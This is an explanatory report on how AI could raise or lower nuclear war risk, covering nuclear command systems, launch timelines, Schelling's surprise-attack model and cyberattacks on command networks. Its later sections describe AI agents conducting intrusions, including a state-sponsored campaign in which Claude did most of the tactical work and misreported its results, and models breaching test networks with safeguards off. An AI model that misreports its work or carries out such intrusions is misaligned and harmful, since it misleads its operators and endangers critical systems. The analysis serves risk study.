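# Artificial intelligence, cyberattacks and nuclear command: how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war

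## Nuclear command and strategic stability

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has them. Each relies on a network of sensors, computers, radio links, command posts and people to find out whether an attack is under way, decide on a response and pass orders to its forces. This network is usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the risk of nuclear war largely through NC3. AI can help attackers break into the network and help defenders protect it. Militaries can use AI to sort warning data, advise a leader in a crisis or take over steps people now carry out. It can also help one state find another's missiles and submarines, which makes the other state's commanders less sure that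 they can safely wait.

### The parts of a nuclear command system

The United States has published far more about its NC3 than other nuclear powers have, so the public literature mostly describes the American system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that it comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They divide its work into five functions, for which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, gives the official meanings:

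- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and events around the world;
- planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons;
- decision-making: assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use them;
- force direction: carrying out a decision to launch, to stop or to disable weapons;
- force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

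*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the hardware of US nuclear command. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic. The main command post is in the Pentagon, with a hardened alternate inside a mountain in Pennsylvania and a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could give orders in flight. Another aircraft trails a long wire antenna to reach submerged submarines with very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater. Many of these systems also carry ordinary military traffic, an overlap that analysts call entanglement.

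Nuclear command systems vary by country. Russia's resembles the American one in size and age. Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler and newer, with less Cold War equipment to replace. India and Pakistan put nuclear decisions under collective bodies and keep their command posts close to the political centre, so a single failure could matter more. An American president, by contrast, decides alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council adopted that rule in 1948, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order.

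A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Officials call this the always/never rule, and the formal terms for its two halves are positive control and negative control. To maintain positive control, the United States keeps duplicate command posts, sends each order over several radio paths, and can launch its silo missiles from an aircraft if the links on the ground fail. For negative control, most of its weapons have electronic locks called permissive action links, two people must act together at critical steps, and no one person knows enough to arm a weapon alone. The two sets of measures conflict, because a lock can jam when the order is real and an extra channel gives a false order another way in. Hays notes that the designers of permissive action links meant them to slow things down, which is at odds with software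 that engineers build for speed.

### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for the hardest case, in which the United States tries to respond to a large Russian missile attack before the warheads land. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American land-based missiles, drew up the unofficial timetable himself. It begins when the Russian missiles launch.

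An infrared satellite detects a missile's exhaust plume within about a minute of launch and sends the data to several warning centres at once. Teams assess the data at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. By minute 4, they must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

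If the answer is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach, usually between minutes 4 and 9. Blair writes that some advisers have missed the call, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do get through only listen unless the president asks for their views. Under the timetable, the head of Strategic Command then has one minute to describe the threat, the response options and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend an option.

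By Blair's figures, the president deliberates from about minute 10 to minute 17, and ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. American practice, which analysts call dual phenomenology, is to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, here infrared and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. On this timeline, the radar data arrive only after the president has heard the options and begun to choose.

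Once the president names an option, the Pentagon's war room asks for a code from a card the president carries. This exchange takes a few seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. It establishes who is giving the order, and nobody at this point reviews whether the order is wise. The Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who described the whole process as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

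The war room sends the order between minutes 18 and 20. It is half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the unlock codes and the codes that crews use to confirm it is genuine. (Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command re-sent a practice launch order as a real one.) Crews check the codes, set the targets and unlock the missiles by minute 22. Missiles in silos launch over the next five minutes, and Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing at about minute 35, and bombers need 8 to 12 hours.

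Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for a missile from Russia and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the American coast, and reports estimates of under ten minutes for the president's part. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, estimates that launching takes about two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for everything before launch, including warning.

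A 15-minute flight is too short for Blair's timetable, in which the first American missile launches at minute 22, seven minutes after the warheads would have landed. Either every stage must be shortened or the president must give up on launching before impact. Warning of regional missiles, such as those India and Pakistan would fire at each other, may last only minutes.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that nuclear decisions don't run in a straight line from detection to launch. In their account, leaders go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, and a launch is one possible outcome, not the default. Many plausible nuclear decisions would take hours or days, and they call the minutes-long case the most dangerous but the least likely. Most of AI's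 possible effects on advice and intelligence would come in the slower kind of crisis, well before the start of the minutes-long launch timeline that Blair describes.

A president has to decide within the seven-minute window only if the United States wants to launch its silo missiles before Russian warheads reach them. People have long argued about whether it should want this, and the answer depends on what makes a nuclear standoff stable.

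### Second strike and the fear of surprise

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this the test of stability. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, distinguishes a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which either side can do so no matter who strikes first. Only the second is stable, because a surprise attack gains nothing. The number of weapons on each side is a poor guide to stability, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive.

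A weapon that can destroy only cities is defensive in the sense that it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Weapons accurate enough to hit missile silos and bomber bases give their owner a reason to use them early, and they also make the opponent nervous. Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces or command system counterforce.

The pressure to strike first can grow even when neither side wants a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and a shot in self-defence becomes hard to tell from any other. The paper examines whether this could happen between two fully rational players.

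The model needs only a little algebra. Say that each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, suffering one at −*h*, and a war that both start at once at 0. Let *P* be the chance that the opponent attacks anyway, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, since surprise pays only if the opponent was not already attacking. Holding back is the better choice as long as

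*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (*h* = 0.5), keeping the peace is rational for a side as long as it believes the chance that its opponent will attack is below 50 per cent. If *h* is 0.9, that limit drops to 10 per cent. Anything that makes a disarming strike look more promising raises *h*, and so lowers the level of suspicion at which war becomes rational.

In this version of the model, each side's worry about the other's fears does not add to the risk of attack, contrary to what Schelling had expected. If both sides know the odds, both hold back when the risk is below the limit for each of them, and both attack when it is above the limit for either one.

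Warning systems reintroduce the spiral. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and for a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it reacts. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to lower its own standard of evidence, and the cycle repeats even though each adjustment is sensible on its own. In the symmetrical version of the model, if a surprise attack is worth less than peace to each side, both would do better to agree to have no warning systems. A more limited agreement on how sensitive the systems should be would be very hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will require when a warning comes. The same difficulty would apply to a threshold set in software.

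This account faces two serious objections. The first is that leaders may not act rationally. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a recent set of essays by security scholars, defines strategic stability much as Schelling would, as mutual deterrence with no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. But it argues that findings from behavioural psychology make the assumption of rational leaders untenable, especially when time is short and people rely on mental shortcuts. This makes the situation worse than in Schelling's model, though his main point about vulnerable forces still holds. The second objection comes from supporters of counterforce weapons. Chambers and colleagues argue that an opponent who knows that the United States could destroy much of its arsenal will be more careful about starting a crisis. That may be true before a crisis,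 but once one has started, the same knowledge gives the opponent a reason to fire early, which is Schelling's concern.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Terminology varies between sources. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* uses "launch under attack" for the same thing, while Hays reserves that phrase for a launch after the first explosions. Chambers and colleagues use "employ before destruction" instead of either term.

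The option of firing on warning exists mainly because of silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait. Silo missiles cannot move, and their locations are known, so a president who learns of a large attack on the silos must use those missiles within minutes or risk losing them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, among the declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019), suggests firing on warning as the best military answer to submarine-launched strikes on the silos. A critique from the Carter administration granted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

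Supporters of the option say that it spoils an attacker's plans, since Russia could never count on destroying US missiles before they launch. They add that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out surprise attack, and that the president can always choose to wait. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option but note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. They think a mistaken launch when there has been no attack is extremely unlikely, and worry more about a wartime leader misreading the effects or intent of an enemy strike.

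Their reassurance is stronger for quiet times than for a crisis. One safeguard they cite is that officers judge a warning against the international situation, so a report of a massive attack on a calm day looks like a fault. In a severe crisis, the same check makes a false warning more believable, because people half expect an attack. By Schelling's reasoning, each side will also have lowered its standard of evidence by then.

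New technology can make nuclear war more or less likely, and Schelling saw early that it is hard to predict which. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) complains that weapons development had "inhumanly compressed the time available" for the worst decisions. But whether an invention is welcome depends on how it is used. Reconnaissance satellites, for instance, might mainly help an attacker find targets, or might mainly warn a defender and so discourage the attack. Much of the argument about AI is likewise about whether its uses will make war more or less likely.

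### What AI adds to older automation

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the air-defence networks of the 1950s, and through the Cold War they followed rules written by engineers, for example that a signal above a certain strength on a certain number of sensors should raise an alert. Such a system can fail badly, but afterwards an engineer can usually find the rule or part that failed. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until the error is small. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. The program may do far better than handwritten rules on cases like its examples, but may fail without any sign of trouble on a case unlike them.

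Three kinds of trained AI system matter for nuclear command. A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Given a heat signature from a satellite, it might assign a probability of 97 per cent to a missile launch and 3 per cent to a sunlit cloud. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and after further training it can answer questions, summarise intelligence reports or draft options for a commander. Its mistakes are harder to catch than a wrong label because they can appear in fluent, well-argued prose. An AI agent is usually a language model connected to other software that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out and uses the result to plan the next. It can search a network, write and run programs or send messages with little human direction. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on an agent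 than to direct it to a task. He also points out that a model can matter even if it is outside the nuclear command, control and communications system, because a summary that an analyst produced with a language model for an unrelated purpose can end up in the assessment that a president hears.

These arrangements are commonly classified by what the person does. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until someone authorises the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, although a supervisor with only two seconds to object is on the loop in name only. With humans *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, which rules out the other two arrangements but does not ensure that the human is well informed. In Blair's timetable, the president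 is fully in the loop but has only the information that sensors, software and briefers could provide in ten minutes.

AI could affect a nuclear decision in five main ways. First, attackers might use AI to break into a command network, and the government that discovers them might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. Second, false or tampered data could corrupt the warning that officers must assess by minute 4. Third, a model could skew the advice a leader hears, whether in those seven minutes or over the days of a slower crisis. Fourth, a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system called Perimeter. Fifth, better surveillance could expose the submarines and mobile missiles on which second-strike capability depends, which in Schelling's terms means a larger *h*.

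## Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems

In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into NORAD's computers and nearly starts a nuclear war, and reportedly asked his staff whether this could really happen. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) repeats an account in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought. American intelligence had been hacking Russian and Chinese communications for years, and the spread of personal computers was making the United States vulnerable to similar hacking. Reagan ordered a series of reviews, which led to a classified directive on computer security in 1984.

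There is no publicly known case of a successful cyberattack on a nuclear command system. How hard such an attack would be depends on the attacker's aim, which could be to gather intelligence, block or delay orders, corrupt warning data, insert a false order, or tamper with components before they reach the system or while technicians service them.

### Five kinds of attack

Gathering intelligence is the least demanding kind of attack. The attacker has to reach a network that carries something useful, stay hidden and get copies out, but doesn't have to act at a particular moment. The main obstacle is that militaries keep their most sensitive networks off the internet, though people still carry files to and from them. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified US military networks, according to *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense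 Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Attackers can also learn a lot about NC3 without breaking into it. The board wrote that intruders had taken large amounts of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors, which could show them which processes run automatically and which need a person. Modernisation makes it harder to keep networks isolated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and want to use commercial ones. Each of these links would give attackers another route into the isolated networks.

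Blocking an order is harder, because the attacker has to stop it on every path at once. The United States can send orders over several radio paths, landlines and satellites. Even a delay might do damage, because in Blair's timetable silo crews have roughly ten minutes between when the order is sent and when Russian warheads arrive. A delay would matter much less for submarines, which can wait.

Digital networks could strengthen or weaken this redundancy. Software can reroute a message around a broken link, and one of the ideas behind the internet came from a 1962 RAND study of how to keep communications going after a physical attack. But once-independent channels may come to depend on the same software or supplier, and one flaw could then disable several of them. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that the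 Pentagon is moving nuclear communications onto "internet-like networks" and digital services that may not have been shown to work in all the conditions of a nuclear war. Federal News Network reported that a later Defense Science Board task force advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default".

A hacker who corrupted warning data could hide a real missile attack or show a false one. A convincing false attack would have to appear on both the infrared satellites and the radars, with matching tracks, at a time when officers would believe it. Dual phenomenology therefore protects against tampering as well as faults, as long as the two data streams stay independent. Both streams feed into a system that collates all the sensor readings for the president and the commanders. If new satellites and radars also share software or suppliers, both could have the same weakness.

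NORAD has had false warnings caused by faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape that someone loaded into a live system by mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if false warnings can happen by accident, it is at least technically possible to cause them on purpose. They also grant that NORAD caught its mistakes, and that an attacker would have to solve problems of planning, control and concealment that don't arise in an accident.

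Inserting a false launch order, the attack people fear from films, is probably the hardest of the five. The attacker must get into a channel that crews listen to and send a message in the right format with the codes valid at that moment. The message must then get past the crews' code check, the two-person rule and the locks on the weapons. Modernisation should weaken authentication less than it weakens isolation, because a well-designed code check still works on a channel that an enemy has entered. The weak point is whatever checks the codes. If software takes over that check from the crew, an attacker who can alter the software no longer needs to fool two people.

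The idea of sending false orders is old. An East German intelligence officer obtained papers on what was allegedly a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. Its methods included computer-simulated voices that would give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyber operations to such plans.

An attacker who tampers with components doesn't need to get past the network's defences, because the victim brings the flaw inside. But the altered part has to pass inspection, end up in the right machine and then work at a useful time without anyone noticing. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union did something like this with 16 electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, which passed every keystroke to Soviet intelligence. The Defense Science Board notes that the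 Americans learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service. It also describes counterfeit parts as widespread in US military systems. Technicians who service a closed system give attackers a similar opening, because they bring in spare parts and updates.

Old, custom-built equipment offers some protection, because an attacker can't buy a copy to study and it may contain little software to corrupt. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, told congressional auditors that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk for this reason. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. NC3 is also coming to contain more information technology, and the Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising it to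 cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Hays points out that supply-chain security was a different problem, or no problem, for the analog systems.

There are still good reasons to replace the old equipment. Gartzke and Lindsay list antiquated infrastructure as one cause of NC3's vulnerability, and in 2015 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the risk to its mission was growing as key parts aged. New systems can also include monitoring that would help detect intruders.

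### The public evidence

In one well-known accidental failure of a nuclear command link, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force, on 23 October 2010. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to the official account in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010). The launch centres send each missile electronic queries about its condition, and these had fallen out of step and jammed the line. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared it to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The Air Force suspected a mechanical part. Officials saw no sign of hacking and said that the missiles could not have launched by accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

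Accounts differ on how serious this was. The Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. *Loss of Control*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says the crews lost their ability to detect and cancel unauthorised launch attempts. These accounts can both be true, because the Air Force has other ways to launch the missiles (positive control), including aircraft, while preventing an unauthorised launch (negative control) becomes harder when crews can't see what their missiles are doing. Trained crews needed about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the fault, which in a crisis would be a long time not to know whether it was an attack. The White House was not briefed until Tuesday.

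The Defense Science Board's study, published in January 2013, is the best-known official warning. Its task force worked for 18 months and sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and many years creating weaknesses in otherwise well-protected systems. The board placed only a few countries there, including the United States, China and Russia. It found that nobody had assessed most US nuclear systems from end to end against such an attacker. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles.

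This was a gap in testing, not a known way to break in. The board's most alarming evidence came from exercises with the wider military. Small teams playing the enemy, using tools that anyone could download, caused so much disruption that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without them. The board concluded that no one could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks. It still expected nuclear deterrence to hold, because the few states capable of such attacks had a lot to lose and the United States could probably work out who was responsible.

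Much of what auditors have published since concerns systems adjacent to nuclear command. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general examined five of the 104 sites that manage missile defence and found unencrypted flash drives, classified servers without locks and software flaws dating back to 1990 (Euronews, 2018). The finding is relevant because some warning radars serve both missile defence and NC3, but it does not show the same lapses in nuclear command. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the NNSA had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those for weapons design, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. The office also reviewed seven NC3 programmes and found remaining gaps, but the example in Air & Space Forces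 Magazine's *GAO* is a procurement problem, a delay of several years to satellite terminals for bombers.

US law now requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. In January 2026, the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW, a secondary name for the Department of Defense since 2025) opened an audit of what the Pentagon has done about cyber risks in its high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). No findings appear to be public yet. A second audit, announced in the summer (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026), will examine whether the national military command system's facilities can keep working through disruptions.

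The evidence that states attack other well-guarded systems is firmer. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Gartzke and Lindsay treat it as an American operation that proved the United States was willing and able to get inside a foreign nuclear facility, although an enrichment plant does not command weapons.

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Unnamed officials later told The Record that a cyberattack had helped keep Iran from firing its air-defence missiles (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*). Cyber Command said publicly only that it had supported the operation. The officials said the operators had targeted a device on a connected military system because the systems at the fortified sites would have been harder to break into. In January 2026, according to officials, cyber operations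 cut power to Venezuela's capital and disrupted air-defence radar during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credits cyber intelligence with helping special forces find Maduro (Otto 2026, *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*).

The most open acknowledgement came on 2 March 2026 (RUSI, *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*), when General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" during a new bombing campaign against Iran (Matishak, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). In November Britain confirmed that it too had run offensive cyber operations, against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (International Business Times, *Britain Confirms Cyber Operations Against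 4 US Adversaries*, 2026). Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons, but this does not mean that the British operations involved their nuclear command systems.

Nuclear command systems are built from sensors and communications, which were also the targets in Iran. But Iran and Venezuela are much weaker than the United States and have no nuclear weapons. Erica Lonergan, a former director of a US government commission on cyber strategy, told The Record that she would not draw conclusions from these cases about a conflict with China.

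No successful cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful intruder would want to keep the attack secret, and so would a victim who discovered it.

### The secrecy problem

The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this secrecy is dangerous. Most military capabilities lose value when the enemy learns about them. Nuclear weapons lose little, because there is no good defence against them and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything, yet it paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. As a result, both superpowers had roughly the same idea of how much damage a war would do. In the theory of war that Gartzke and Lindsay use, this kind of agreement keeps the peace,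 because states fight when they expect different outcomes. If they expected the same outcome, they could settle on terms that reflect the likely result and avoid the losses of fighting.

An attacker does better to use a cyber weapon than to threaten with it. The weapon depends on a weakness that the victim doesn't know about, and a threat detailed enough to be believable would also reveal what to repair. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders had a fix within weeks of its discovery.

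Suppose that during a crisis, state A has secretly disabled state B's ability to retaliate. A sees no reason to back down, and neither does B, because B is counting on a deterrent it no longer has. A could correct B's mistake by revealing the attack, but then B would repair the damage and A would lose its advantage.

Schelling's model of surprise attack can put rough numbers on this, although Gartzke and Lindsay don't use it. If the intrusion raises *h*, the value to A of a successful surprise attack, from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk of attack that A will tolerate drops from 50 to 10 per cent. B doesn't know about the intrusion and still assumes 50 per cent. If B then puts its forces on alert and A comes to believe that an attack is 30 per cent likely, B will think it has taken a tolerable risk, but 30 per cent is well above the level at which A would strike.

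Not every intrusion stays hidden, and a government can also believe in one that never happened. Gartzke and Lindsay work through the combinations:

| What the target notices | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because both sides stand firm |
| An intrusion it can't repair | The opponent can bluff, or the target fires before it loses its weapons | The opponent can extract concessions, or the target fires before it loses its weapons |
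| An intrusion it repairs | Distrust grows and the crisis may spiral | Distrust grows and the crisis may spiral |

Most earlier writers worried about the middle row, where a government discovers weaknesses in its command system and launches its weapons while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that danger but consider an undetected intrusion worse, because a government that knows it is weak may compromise instead. They expect the most trouble between unequal opponents such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state can get in, and the weaker one may not notice and may push a crisis to the brink of war because it believes its few weapons protect it. Between the United States and Russia, good defences make the attempt riskier. They describe the overall effect as a slight increase in a risk that is still tiny.

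### Whether an attacker could rely on an intrusion

All this assumes that A trusts its intrusion to work, but A has good reasons to doubt it. A can't test the attack on the real system without risking discovery. If B replaces a server or changes a procedure for unrelated reasons, the intrusion may stop working without A knowing. Blocking one path also leaves the others open. Lindsay (2019) himself later wrote that the difficulty of getting remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". According to Lawfare, even the success in Iran suggests that cyber operations have only a short time to make a significant difference once a war starts.

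This is a good answer to the fear that a leader will stand firm because a cyber weapon has made the country safe. If an intrusion has an 80 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, the attacker still has a one in five chance of losing cities, and few leaders would call that safe. An attacker who knew those odds would probably be almost as cautious as before, so B's overconfidence would do less harm.

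But leaders may never be told how likely an intrusion is to work. An agency that has spent years on one has reasons to sound sure of it, and secrecy limits the number of people who could object. An unreliable intrusion can also be worth using. To a leader who already believes that war is coming, even a 50 per cent chance of blunting the retaliation may look better than suffering it in full. Gartzke and Lindsay predict that the stronger of two unequal adversaries will almost certainly prepare such operations for this purpose, in case deterrence fails.

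Uncertainty also pushes an attacker to act early, because the next repair may remove its access. Gartzke and Lindsay see this pressure in CANOPY WING. The Soviet Union would soon have restored its blinded systems and expected an attack, so blinding them would have worked only once and made sense only together with a strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

The reply therefore gives reason to think a cold-blooded gamble in peacetime is much less likely, but it is less reassuring about a severe crisis. The evidence doesn't settle how much weight each side of the argument deserves. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study based on wargames, notes that researchers cannot yet tell which paths from cyber operations to nuclear instability are more likely than others. The operations of 2025 and 2026 show that a skilled attacker can time a cyberattack to support a bombing raid, but governments publicise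 their successes and rarely their failed intrusions. The balance could also shift if AI makes intrusions cheaper or more reliable.

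## What AI changes in cyber attack and defence

In tests at the end of 2026, AI systems broke into a well-secured simulated company network from start to finish without human help. But nobody was defending the network, and a nuclear command system is a very different target. AI has clearly made some parts of an intrusion cheaper and faster, but it is less clear that the difficulty of those parts is what has kept attackers out of nuclear command systems.

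An intrusion usually has six stages. The attacker studies the target, finds a flaw in its software or set-up, uses the flaw to get in, moves from the first machine to the ones that matter, stays hidden for as long as the job takes, and finally causes an effect, such as copying files or cutting a link. All six have to work, so the chance of success depends mostly on the hardest stages. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance at each of the first four stages and a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two. The whole attack then works about 16 per cent of the time. If AI raises the first four to 99 per cent and leaves the last two unchanged, the attack's chance of success rises only to about 24 per cent.

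### From finding flaws to crossing a network

Of all cyber tasks, AI has the longest record in finding software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair these flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, so their success wasn't limited to planted flaws, which may be easier to spot. However, the systems had access to the programs' source code, which an outsider attacking a military network usually lacks.

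General-purpose models soon did similar work. The American company Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and reported that the model could find and exploit flaws on its own in a very wide range of software.

A flaw is only useful to an attacker who can turn it into access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through to reach a goal. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones,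 and its builders left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find unintended routes. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an attacker could afford to try thousands of networks. Thesis9 cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

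OpenAI had already said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it planned to limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Restricting access keeps such a model from ordinary criminals for a while, but it doesn't stop a government from using a comparable model of its own.

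### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude as an agent against about thirty organisations worldwide. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

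That percentage measures how much of the labour the attackers automated. It is a poor guide to how much skill people still had to supply, because a few human decisions may have mattered more than thousands of routine steps.

A year later, AI-assisted attacks had become common. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the rise to attackers who took software that security teams use to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

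The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that these attackers exploited. It said the tools were fast and inexpensive, searched exhaustively and learned quickly from failure, but it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is evidence that AI can exploit neglected systems on a large scale. We can infer less from it about a network whose owners have spent decades worrying about hostile governments.

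### Staying hidden and causing an effect

The public evidence is thinnest for the last two stages. The NCSC described the new attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that this may change if future versions put more weight on stealth. Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from. An intruder in a command network might have to stay undetected for months or years, which a test lasting a few hours cannot measure.

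Some analysts expect that AI will before long be able to run an attack on a well-defended network for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. They call such a system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. They base their estimate of when it might arrive on measurements by the AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that AI capabilities doubled about every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in cyber tasks. If the trend continues, such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. The analysts call this a naive extrapolation, because success at longer test tasks may not carry over to a real campaign. The extrapolation could also underestimate the pace of progress. Models went from first completing The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy every time in about eight months, which is only one doubling at the measured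 rate.

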